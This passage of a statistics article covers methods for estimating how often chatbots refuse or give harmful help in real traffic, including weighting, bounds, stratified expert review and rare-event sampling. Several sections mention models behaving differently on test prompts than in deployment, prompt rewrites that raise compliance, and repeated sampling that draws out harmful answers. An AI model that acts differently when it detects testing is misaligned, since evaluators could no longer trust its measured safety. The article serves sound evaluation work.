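Guerdan and colleagues also give a confidence interval, whose squared standard error is the variance of the predictions across the target sample divided by *n_target*, plus the average of *w²(y − m)²* in the test set divided by *n_set*. Large weights widen the interval quickly because they are squared. Guerdan and colleagues fit the predictions and weights on different data from the items they score. In simulations, their intervals stayed valid under stronger sampling bias than those of PPI++, which assumes that the human-labeled items are a random subset.

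The interval must also account for uncertainty about the target population's mix of prompts. For the harmful compliance rate in the worked example, the 500 harmful test prompts alone give a 95% interval of about 41% to 50%. If the evaluator estimated the share of subtle prompts from the 40 harmful ones in the reviewed sample, the interval widens to about 36% to 55%. Testing more prompts would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small reviewed sample.

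### Effective sample size and overlap

Unequal weights cost precision. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, monitor this cost with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision. For the set with 250 prompts per stratum, it is 1,000² / 3,615, or about 277. The weighted rates are correct on average, but the 250 ordinary prompts carry 95% of the weight.

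That single number can mislead about particular rates. Among the 500 harmful prompts, the effective sample size is 400 and the standard error of the compliance rate is 2.3 points. A simple random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about 20 harmful ones, for a standard error of about 11 points. The set estimates over-refusal much less precisely. If the model's true refusal rate on ordinary prompts is 0.2%, there is a 61% chance that it refuses none of the 250 in the set. With no refusals observed, the true rate could be anything up to about 1.2%, so over-refusal could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.8%.

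A high effective sample size is not evidence that the evaluation set overlaps with the target population. The curated set from the first section contains 500 plainly harmful prompts and 500 alarming benign ones. An evaluator who knows that 2% of the target is harmful might give each harmful prompt a weight of 0.04 and each benign one a weight of 1.96. The effective sample size would be about 520, nearly twice that of the sound set, but the estimates would be badly wrong.

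| Rate | Unweighted | Weighted to 2% harmful | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate over all prompts | 59% | 21.6% | 1.88% |
| Harmful completions per 100,000 prompts | 1,000 | 40 | 910 |

These weights treat every harmful prompt as plain and every benign prompt as alarming. The prior-odds correction for guard models fails on this set for the same reason.

Comparing the weighted set's features with the target's can reveal some remaining differences. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this for census data with 818 features. In one of its two source samples, weighting reduced the largest standardized difference in a feature's mean from 0.558 to 0.156 and left an effective sample size of 74.5% of the original. The paper reports the remaining imbalance as a limitation. In the curated set, this check would reveal the problem only if the evaluator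 had recorded how alarming and how explicit the prompts were.

Landesberg and Narayan show that estimates with a large effective sample size can still be inaccurate. They estimated the quality of several model configurations using responses from a different configuration, weighting each response by how likely the configuration being evaluated was to write it. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. For configurations that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region typical of the configuration being evaluated.

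A doubly robust estimator ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, no better than the 94.4% achieved by generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge. With poor overlap, the weighted term mostly added noise.

Poor overlap can also make an adjusted estimate worse than an unadjusted one. *RAW* (2026) studies whether refusals make users less likely to continue a conversation. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the unadjusted difference was −16 percentage points and the doubly robust estimate was −25. The model had refused 68% of risky prompts, so the estimator had to extrapolate from relatively few answered ones. The researchers consider the −25 estimate an over-correction.

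### What the data allow when strata are missing

When the set lacks a whole stratum, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. In the curated set, the model answers 2% of the plainly harmful prompts, which corresponds to 10 harmful completions per 100,000 prompts in the population. The set has no subtle prompts, so the model might answer none or all of the 1,500 in the population. The total is therefore between 10 and 1,510 harmful completions, and the harmful compliance rate is between 0.5% and 75.5%. The overall refusal rate is even less certain, between 1.1% and 97.6%, because the set also lacks ordinary prompts.

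These limits, named after the economist Charles Manski, assume that the evaluator knows the size of each stratum but nothing about how the model responds to prompts in the missing ones. They are wide because the data include no prompts from those strata, and adding more prompts of the same two kinds would barely narrow them.

Adding an assumption narrows these ranges. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), a paper on estimating treatment effects, limits the difference between two groups' average outcomes to a chosen amount, K. An evaluator might assume that compliance on subtle prompts is within 30 percentage points of the 2% on plain ones. The number of harmful completions would then be between 10 and 490, which excludes the true value of 910. K would have to be at least 58 points to include it. Because a narrow range is credible only if its K is,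 a report should give the range for several values of K.

### The AIR-Bench and WildChat calculation

Yu and colleagues multiply the share of AIR-Bench prompts a model doesn't refuse in each harm category by that category's prevalence in WildChat. This is standardisation with harm category as the only feature. They report the results for Claude 3 Haiku twice, and the two versions differ on sexual content and violence. The table shows unrefused prompts per 100,000.

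| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate, main text | Printed result | Result by formula | Refusal rate, appendix | Printed result, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 84.8% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 80.6% | 1,150 |

The appendix figures follow from the formula. The main table seems to have swapped the two rows' refusal rates and results, but not their prevalences. The figures of 150 and 900 given earlier were based on the main table's refusal rates, so the correct figures are probably 120 and 1,150. The mistake affects one of the paper's examples, which contrasts 7 unrefused prompts about hate or toxicity with 1,150 about violence. With the appendix figure of 120 for violence, the ratio falls from about 160 to about 17.

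The appendix's further claim that the calculation preserves model rankings is true within a category, because every model's rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but it can be false for a total. Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85% of prompts across the four categories, and Llama 3 8B refuses 83%. But Opus refuses a smaller share of sexual prompts than Llama does, and those are by far the most common. Adding up the four categories gives about 2,000 unrefused prompts per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama.

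One minus the refusal rate can overstate how often a model gives harmful help. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores a response 1 for a refusal, 0 for harmful help and 0.5 if it is ambiguous or doesn't engage with the request. The refusal rate is the share of responses that score 1, so one minus that rate includes responses that score 0.5 as well as those that score 0.

The prevalences have a similar problem, because they are the shares of user messages that OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged in each category, not the shares that break a policy. They also depend heavily on the source of the conversations. Zhao and colleagues report that the tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M (another large collection of chats) and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which contains conversations that users chose to share. They suggest that WildChat's anonymity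 attracted people with toxic requests. LMSYS-Chat-1M also differs from ordinary traffic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes its conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and aim only to show that prevalence changes the results, and their calculation may be good enough for that. Applied to the three versions of GPT-3.5 that WildChat's chatbot used, the formula gives about 3,300 to 4,400 unrefused prompts per 100,000 across the four categories. In the logs, the Moderation tool flagged 5,180 of every 100,000 chatbot messages. The two figures measure different things, and about a quarter of the conversations used GPT-4, but the formula gets the order of magnitude right. Most flagged user messages are sexual,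 so this comparison is weak evidence about the rarer categories.

A newer example in the same paper shows how much such totals depend on the number of users. In a test about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm is about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mainly because the calculation gives the two platforms shares of 59% and 3%, respectively. The estimate may help a health agency decide where to look first, but it isn't evidence that one model behaves worse.

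### Do benchmark prompts resemble real ones in the same category?

Category weights work only if the model refuses benchmark prompts as often as it refuses real prompts in the same category. Suppose Claude 3 Haiku refuses at the benchmark rate for half of real sexual requests and at half that rate for the rest. The estimate for sexual content would then rise from 1,150 to about 2,350, even though the prevalence and the benchmark score hadn't changed.

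The way AIR-Bench's prompts were written could make estimated refusal rates too high or too low. Language models wrote the basic prompts under instructions that included "risky intention clarity", meaning that a human reader should easily see the harmful purpose. That probably makes the prompts easier to refuse than typical harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite them in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority, because earlier research had found that such changes made models comply more often. Nobody has measured the net effect of these two choices relative to real traffic.

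AIR-Bench also tests single messages, whereas about 41% of WildChat conversations have several turns. Zhao and colleagues observe that users often leave out details and need more than one message to get what they want. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch earlier, when models trained on existing toxicity datasets, mostly from social media, did poorly on real chatbot queries.

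*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to measure how closely test prompts resemble deployment prompts. The probe classed 14.8% of the test prompts as similar to deployment. Rewriting them to look more realistic raised the share to 26.4%, while random rewriting raised it only to 15.1%. These percentages depend on the classification threshold, and the probe may be detecting superficial differences that don't affect refusal. Still, if the model can distinguish test prompts from real ones, its refusal rate may differ between them.

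Two sets of test prompts written for the same purpose can rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a fixed set of benign prompts with newly generated ones. Claude 3.5 answered about 67% of the prompts in each set, but GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. If both sets belong to the category "benign prompts that look unsafe", weighting by that category can't determine which ranking applies to real users.

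Finer features would help if someone has measured them in both the evaluation set and the target population. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, then discarded rewrites that had lost necessary information. This filter could change the mix of easy and hard questions, so they sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well the tested models had answered them, and weighted the remaining rewrites to restore the original mix. They could do this because they had results for every original question, including those whose rewrites they discarded. Writing style still had a large effect on scores after the reweighting. These were tests of ability, so the effect on refusal may differ in size, but style is a plausible feature to record.

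### Allowing for selection that nobody recorded

Evaluators can rarely be sure that the recorded features capture everything that influenced selection, but they can ask how strong the unrecorded selection would have to be to change the conclusion. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a method by Aronow and Lee that lets the unknown selection probabilities take any value between two fixed limits.

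For a yes-or-no outcome the calculation is short. Let *p* be the measured harmful compliance rate, and suppose that answered and refused harmful prompts differ in their average chance of entering the set by at most a factor of Λ, in either direction. The true rate then lies between:

p / [p + Λ(1 − p)] and Λp / [Λp + (1 − p)]

In the earlier example, the set includes 30% of the harmful prompts a model refuses and 10% of those it answers. The measured compliance rate is 25%, and Λ = 3 gives a range of 10% to 50%. The true rate is 50%, at the upper limit, because the two inclusion rates differ by a factor of 3, the most that the assumption allows.

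The measured rate on the curated set is 2%. With Λ = 10, the range is 0.2% to 17%, still far below the true rate of 45.5%. The range includes the true rate only if Λ is at least about 41. Few evaluators would allow for selection that strong, but choosing only plain prompts produces it in this population.

Reporting the value of Λ at which a claim fails is often more useful. A developer who measures 2% harmful compliance and claims that the true rate is below 10% is assuming that refused prompts were at most 5.4 times as likely to enter the set as answered ones. A reader who knows how the prompts were chosen can judge whether that assumption is plausible, and it isn't if the set came from a filter that kept only blunt requests.

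*Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) places this kind of limit on a scale. It runs from a single estimate, when the recorded features explain all the selection, to a worst-case range of the Manski type, when the unrecorded selection can be arbitrarily strong. Miratrix and colleagues narrow their ranges by assuming that the outcome's distribution has a particular shape, such as a symmetric distribution of exam scores. That won't help with refusals, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome fully determines its distribution. These ranges also leave out sampling error, which the evaluator has to add.

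### Carrying results to a new setting

Researchers have recently begun to treat the transfer of evaluation results as a separate statistical problem. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark by weighting its results on an old one, without running any code from the new benchmark. It relies on the fact that, for a fixed model and scoring method, the expected score depends only on the distribution of prompts. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates scores weighted to a deployment's mix of tasks and uses automatic signals to reduce noise in the estimates. It assumes that the mix changes but the results for each kind of task do not.

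When a transferred estimate is wrong, the error alone isn't enough to identify which assumption failed. Afrin and Shihab treat it as one hypothesis that outcomes changed within a kind of case, and as another that some kinds of case were missing. They don't infer that outcomes changed just because one weighting method failed. The weights may also have been badly estimated.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) separates the possible causes of a difference in error rates. Its setting is drug discovery, where chemists discarded many compounds as unsafe before anyone tested them. A computer model that predicts safety has one error rate on the tested compounds, another on all the compounds chemists proposed, and a third on the compounds that AI systems now generate. The difference between the first and third rates is the sum of the effects of past selection, a new mix of compounds,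 and a new context of use.

Weighting a filtered set to match last month's traffic adjusts only for how the filter selected prompts. Next month's users may send different prompts, and a new system prompt may change how the model responds to the same user prompts. Weights based on prompt features cannot correct for that change in the model's responses.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing a transferred estimate on a small labeled sample from each new setting, by checking whether the average difference between predicted and actual scores is zero. Their calibration passed for three configurations and failed for a fourth, designed to be unhelpful, where it was off by 0.31. For refusals, a first check needs no labels, because the predicted refusal rate can be compared with the rate in a traffic log. Weighting the curated set to 2% harmful gives a predicted refusal rate of 21.6%, which a logged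 rate of 1.88% would rule out.

An evaluator who finds that subtle requests are missing can usually collect some and run the model on them, which replaces a range of 10 to 1,510 with an estimate. This costs far less than the laboratory or animal studies that may be needed when nobody has tested a class of compounds.

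## Drawing a new sample that supports population estimates

An evaluator with labeling budget left can choose each prompt's sampling probability instead of trying to reconstruct it afterward. When accurate labels are expensive but rough ones are easy to get, the usual method is two-phase sampling. First, a classifier scores every prompt in the target population. The evaluator then divides the prompts into strata by score, draws some at random from every stratum, and records their sampling probabilities. Experts judge the drawn prompts and the model's responses, and the evaluator weights each verdict by the inverse of the prompt's sampling probability.

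The classifier's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the classifier's scores affect how likely experts are to see a prompt, not how they judge it. Bias arises if some prompts have no chance of selection, and the prompts most likely to be excluded are those the classifier scores as harmless.

### Why experts need to see unflagged prompts

Doctors often order an expensive or invasive reference test only for patients whose first test was positive. A study of only those patients overlooks most of the disease that the first test missed, an error called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

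Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a screening scan.

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling both groups up to everyone scanned gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%. This correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, the choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to disease. An evaluator can guarantee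 the equivalent for prompts by drawing them at random.

In the example population of 100,000 prompts, annotators flagged 1,770 as harmful. The model produced 910 harmful completions, 280 on flagged prompts and 630 on unflagged ones. If experts reviewed all 1,770 flagged prompts and no others, they would find the 280 harmful completions there and miss the other 630.

Content moderators face the same problem. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6%. The company acknowledged that this figure doesn't count what it failed to remove, and said it relies instead on prevalence, which it estimates from what people see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the term. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital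 Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend reporting recall (also called sensitivity), the share of violations that are removed, because literal accuracy is uninformative when violations are rare. Estimating recall requires labels on content that nobody removed, and they propose stratified sampling to reduce the number needed.

Having experts review the flagged prompts and a cheap model review the rest still leaves the estimates biased. Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones overstates both sensitivity and specificity.

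Reviewing a few unflagged prompts isn't enough either. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100% if biopsies had found disease in none of the 40 people with normal scans, 87% if they had found it in one, and 77% if they had found it in two. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the reference test, mostly those with high screening results. The corrected accuracy estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

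### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the model's response to prompt *i* was a harmful completion and 0 otherwise, and let *πᵢ* be the prompt's sampling probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the total number of harmful completions is:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled prompts. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest thinking of the weight 1/*πᵢ* as the number of population units that a sampled unit represents. The estimator is unbiased because prompt *i* contributes *yᵢ*/*πᵢ* with probability *πᵢ* and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is *yᵢ*. This holds only if every *πᵢ* is above zero, which is the overlap condition again.

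Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the variance:

variance = Σᵢ [(1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ] yᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [(πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢπⱼ)] yᵢyⱼ

Both sums run over the whole population, and *πᵢⱼ* is the chance that prompts *i* and *j* both enter the sample. The first term grows as sampling probabilities fall. A harmful completion adds 9 to the variance if its sampling probability is 1 in 10, and 99 if it is 1 in 100. The second term is zero if the evaluator draws each prompt independently.

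If the evaluator instead draws a fixed number of prompts from each stratum, the formula simplifies to one in a lecture by Zhu (2023):

variance = Σₕ Nₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) Sₕ² / nₕ

Stratum *h* contains *Nₕ* prompts, and the evaluator draws *nₕ* of them. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Sₕ²* is approximately *pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*), where *pₕ* is the share of prompts in the stratum with a harmful completion. The factor (1 − *nₕ*/*Nₕ*) accounts for sampling from a finite population. Omitting it from the figures below raises the standard errors by only about 1%.

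An evaluator can change the sampling probabilities during a study if they record them. *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, a study of depression in early pregnancy, planned to interview 54% of the women who screened positive and 6% of those who screened negative. Fewer women screened positive than expected, so the researchers adjusted the fractions partway through.

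### How to divide 2,000 labels

Suppose the budget covers 2,000 expert reviews in the worked example's population. About 15.8% of flagged prompts led to harmful completions, compared with 0.64% of unflagged ones.

| Allocation | Flagged prompts reviewed | Unflagged prompts reviewed | Standard error of the estimated total (true value 910) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 249 |
| Simple random sample | about 35 | about 1,965 | 212 |
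| Proportional to stratum size | 35 | 1,965 | 208 |
| One fifth flagged | 400 | 1,600 | 199 |
| Neyman | 152 | 1,848 | 190 |

Neyman allocation minimises the variance by making *nₕ* proportional to *Nₕ* × *Sₕ*. That product is 1,770 × 0.365 = 646 for flagged prompts and 98,230 × 0.0798 = 7,839 for unflagged ones, so 92% of the labels go to unflagged prompts. The allocation still oversamples flagged prompts, drawing 8.6% of them and 1.9% of unflagged ones.

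Equal allocation does worse than ignoring the classifier. It reviews about half as many unflagged prompts as a simple random sample would, yet unflagged prompts account for 69% of the harmful completions. Experts would find about six harmful completions among the 1,000 unflagged prompts reviewed, and each would count as 98 in the estimate. Finding four would give an estimated total of about 670, and finding nine would give about 1,160.

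Heavily oversampling flagged prompts reduces the standard error only if the classifier misses few harmful completions. With equal allocation in this population, the classifier must flag more than half of them, and the annotators' labels flag only 31%. If a better classifier flagged the same number of prompts but caught 90% of the harmful completions, the standard error would be 98 with equal allocation and 87 with Neyman allocation. Even then, Neyman allocation would put 77% of the labels in the unflagged stratum.

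Using the classifier's scores to create more strata can reduce the standard error more than adjusting the allocation. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged prompts contain 500 of the 630 missed harmful completions. Making those prompts a separate stratum would reduce the standard error under Neyman allocation from 190 to 126, with no additional labels.

Suppose experts review the Neyman sample and find 24 harmful completions among the flagged prompts and 12 among the unflagged ones. The weights are 1,770 / 152 = 11.64 for flagged prompts and 98,230 / 1,848 = 53.15 for unflagged ones. The estimated total number of harmful completions is 24 × 11.64 + 12 × 53.15 = 917, with a 95% interval of about 540 to 1,290. Dividing this total by the number of harmful prompts, estimated from the same reviews, gives the estimated harmful compliance rate. Its standard error would be about 6.6 percentage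 points, compared with 7.9 for a simple random sample. That is still imprecise, but the interval would be centered near the true rate of 45.5%, whereas the curated set gave 2%.

**Choosing an allocation before harm rates are known.** Neyman allocation depends on the share of harmful completions in each stratum, which is part of what the evaluator is trying to learn. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating each stratum's variance would take many labels. If experts reviewed only 200 unflagged prompts in a pilot, there would be a 28% chance of finding no harmful completions, and putting that zero into the Neyman formula would allocate no further labels to the stratum with most of the harm. A cautious guess, such as 1%, is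 safer than an observed zero. Avoiding extreme allocations matters more than finding the exact optimum, because placing anywhere from 80% to 98% of labels in the unflagged stratum gives a standard error within about 10% of the minimum.

The best allocation also depends on which rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Wrong refusals can occur only among the 1,880 prompts that the model refused, which the evaluator can easily find in a log. By reviewing a random 200 of them, the evaluator could estimate the 790 wrong refusals with a standard error of about 66. Measuring harmful completions takes far more labels because they could be anywhere among the 98,120 answered prompts.

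Some evaluators want examples of failures as well as an estimate. In the worked population, equal allocation would yield about 164 harmful completions, compared with 36 under Neyman allocation and 18 in a simple random sample. A developer who wants to repair the model might reasonably accept a less precise estimate to get more examples. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) similarly concludes that two-phase designs are not necessarily more efficient for measuring disease prevalence but may be worthwhile if a second study needs the cases.

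Two-phase sampling also has to justify the cost of running the classifier. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen et al., 2012) compares it with having experts classify everyone in a smaller sample. The expert-only design was more precise in some cases where the classifier had 80% sensitivity and specificity and expert labels cost only five times as much as the classifier's. For prompts the cost ratio is probably much larger, which favors two phases. The paper also proposes using no experts and classifying some people twice with the imperfect test. This assumes that repeated errors are independent, but a model may well make the same mistake both times it classifies a subtle prompt.

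### Using scores instead of a few strata

An evaluator can also give each prompt its own sampling probability. Pinterest does this daily to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which weights each item *j* by:

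wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Here *Cⱼ* is the number of views, *sⱼ* is a classifier's risk score, and the exponents ν and γ control how much each affects the weight. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its weight. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, and the constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero.

To sample from a stream too large to store, the system draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(*U*)/*w*, and keeps the items with the smallest results. One sample can provide estimates by country, age of content or part of the site, but small groups will have few sampled items and so wide intervals.

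Any positive minimum sampling probability ε keeps the estimator unbiased, but a very small ε can make it unstable. If a harmful completion in the worked example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled and was sampled, it would count as 10,000 harmful completions, eleven times the true total. Evaluators using this method for prompts may therefore want to set ε well above zero.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine strata with individual scores in a method called stratified importance sampling. The evaluator draws from each stratum in proportion to its size, but favors higher-scoring items within it. The estimated error rate is:

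estimate = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) Σₖ zⱼₖ × pⱼ(xⱼₖ) / qⱼ(xⱼₖ)

In this formula, *wⱼ* is stratum *j*'s share of the population, and *zⱼₖ* is 1 if the *k*th sampled item *xⱼₖ* is an error. The ratio *pⱼ*/*qⱼ* is the item's chance of selection under uniform sampling within the stratum divided by its actual chance, so oversampled items count for less.

They tested the method on six datasets of images or tabular records. The results below are efficiencies relative to simple random sampling, so a value of 6 means a random sample would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

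| Dataset | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images of handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary records | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary records | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Breast cancer records | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (tabular) | 80 | not listed | 3.44 | 2.20 |

Combining the methods usually helped. On the breast cancer data, it made up for scores that, used alone, did slightly worse than random sampling. But scores alone did better on Digits, and on the proprietary data with 2,500 labels the difference was well within the margin of error. An adaptive method that updates its sampling as labels arrive reached 10.31 on MNIST.

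The MNIST classifier was wrong on 0.99% of images, close to the 0.91% of prompts in the worked population that lead to harmful completions. An efficiency of 8.97 would reduce the standard error on the 910 harmful completions from 212 to about 71, whereas Neyman allocation with two strata has an efficiency of only 1.25. But such a gain may not carry over to chatbots and would need to be tested. In these experiments, the scores came from the MNIST classifier's confidence or uncertainty, which often predicts its errors. With a subtly harmful prompt, both the chatbot and the classifier scoring it may fail to detect the harm, so the prompt would get a low score when the chatbot is likely to answer it.

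### Combining cheap judge labels with expert ones

Two-phase sampling uses cheap labels to decide what experts review. Prediction-powered inference also uses them in the estimate itself. A judge labels every response in the population, experts label a random sample, and the evaluator uses the differences between their verdicts to correct the judge's total:

estimated rate = judge's rate over all responses + average of (expert verdict − judge verdict) over the sample

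Suppose a judge catches 80% of the 910 harmful responses in the worked population and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It flags 728 harmful responses and 495 others, so its total of 1,223 is 34% too high. If experts review a random sample of 2,000 responses, the expected correction is −313 per 100,000, so the corrected estimate is right on average. Its standard error is 184 per 100,000, compared with 212 for the expert labels alone.

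The correction can be improved by giving the judge less influence. The version called PPI++ uses a factor λ:

estimated rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate over all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.59, which reduces the standard error to 154. If the judge were no better than chance, the best λ would be 0 and the evaluator would lose only the cost of running the judge.

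The judge helps even more if the evaluator uses its verdicts to choose the sample. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 24 responses that the judge had flagged. Treating flagged and unflagged responses as separate strata and using Neyman allocation would raise that to 248 and reduce the standard error to 108. When sampling probabilities differ, each difference between expert and judge must be divided by the response's sampling probability, which makes the estimator a form of the doubly robust estimator. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) compared several estimators and preferred one from the same family, which they found more robust than imputation or other weighting methods and about as efficient.

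Pinterest instead has a language model label only the sampled items, and experts check a subsample to estimate the model's error rates. Dobi and colleagues report that this takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review and less than a tenth of the cost. Since violations are rare, they worry mainly about false positives, and they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They draw the items for checking from the same probability sample because a test set collected for convenience could give the wrong error rates.

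### Several prompts from one user

Prompts from the same user tend to resemble each other, so a hundred prompts from one person usually tell an evaluator less than one prompt from each of a hundred people. If the evaluator samples users and then reviews *m* prompts from each, the variance is larger than for a simple random sample by a factor of about:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. With ten prompts per user and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 2,000 labels would be worth about 714 independent ones, and the standard error on the 910 harmful completions would rise from 212 to 355. Reviewing whole conversations has a similar cost, although experts may need the context to judge a prompt correctly.

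Drawing individual prompts at random from the full log avoids this problem if the claim is only about that month's traffic. The problem remains for a claim about future traffic, because the month's users are then a sample of possible users. Suppose one person was responsible for 300 of the month's 910 harmful completions. Without that person, the total would have been 610. An evaluator can account for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of prompts and recalculating the rate each time.

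### When experts find nothing

If a sample contains no harmful completions, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the evaluator were certain that the rate was zero. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would still produce no events reasonably often. With a true rate *p* and *n* independent draws, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

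upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Finding no harmful completions in 2,000 random prompts rules out rates above about 0.15%, or 150 per 100,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 random prompts with no harmful completions, and even one would raise the bound.

The bound depends on the sampling and on the reviewers. If the expert reviewers recognised only 60% of harmful completions, the bound would be about 5/n. With the design effect of 2.8 from the previous example, 2,000 prompts would give a bound of 0.42% instead of 0.15%. A bound from one stratum applies only to that stratum, so finding no harmful completions in 500 plainly harmful prompts would not bound the rate for subtle ones. If the pilot of 200 unflagged prompts found none, the unflagged stratum could still contain almost 1,500.

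### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A harmful completion may be rare because few users send the prompts that cause it, or because the model usually refuses those prompts but occasionally answers. If *P(c)* is the share of traffic made up of prompt *c* and *r(c)* is the chance that the model gives a harmful response to it, the population rate is:

rate = Σ P(c) × r(c)

A prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries and succeeds half the time contributes as much to this rate as one that makes up half of all queries and succeeds 1 time in 10,000. Sampling more traffic helps find the first kind, while running the same prompt repeatedly helps measure the second.

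Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open models 313 harmful questions without disguising them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they generated 10,000 varied responses per question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful response. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models that looked equally safe in a single attempt differed when each question was asked repeatedly.

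Some of these apparent successes may be judging errors, because a judge's false alarms accumulate over 10,000 responses. The judge was a version of StrongREJECT, and human reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* disagreed with most of that judge's flags on that paper's data. The increase is large enough that testing with single attempts almost certainly misses some risk, but its exact size depends on the judge.

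Generating 10,000 responses per question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under that distribution. This is the same principle as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, applied to responses instead of prompts. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

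In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate rare-event probabilities without using a second distribution. Their method pauses generation at several points, uses more computation to continue the partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event, and adjusts their weights to compensate. They prove that the estimate is unbiased even if the method continues the wrong partial responses, though a poor choice makes the estimate less precise.

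Neither method provides a rate for a chatbot's traffic unless the prompts are also representative of that traffic. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without trying to get around the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be inaccurate for others.

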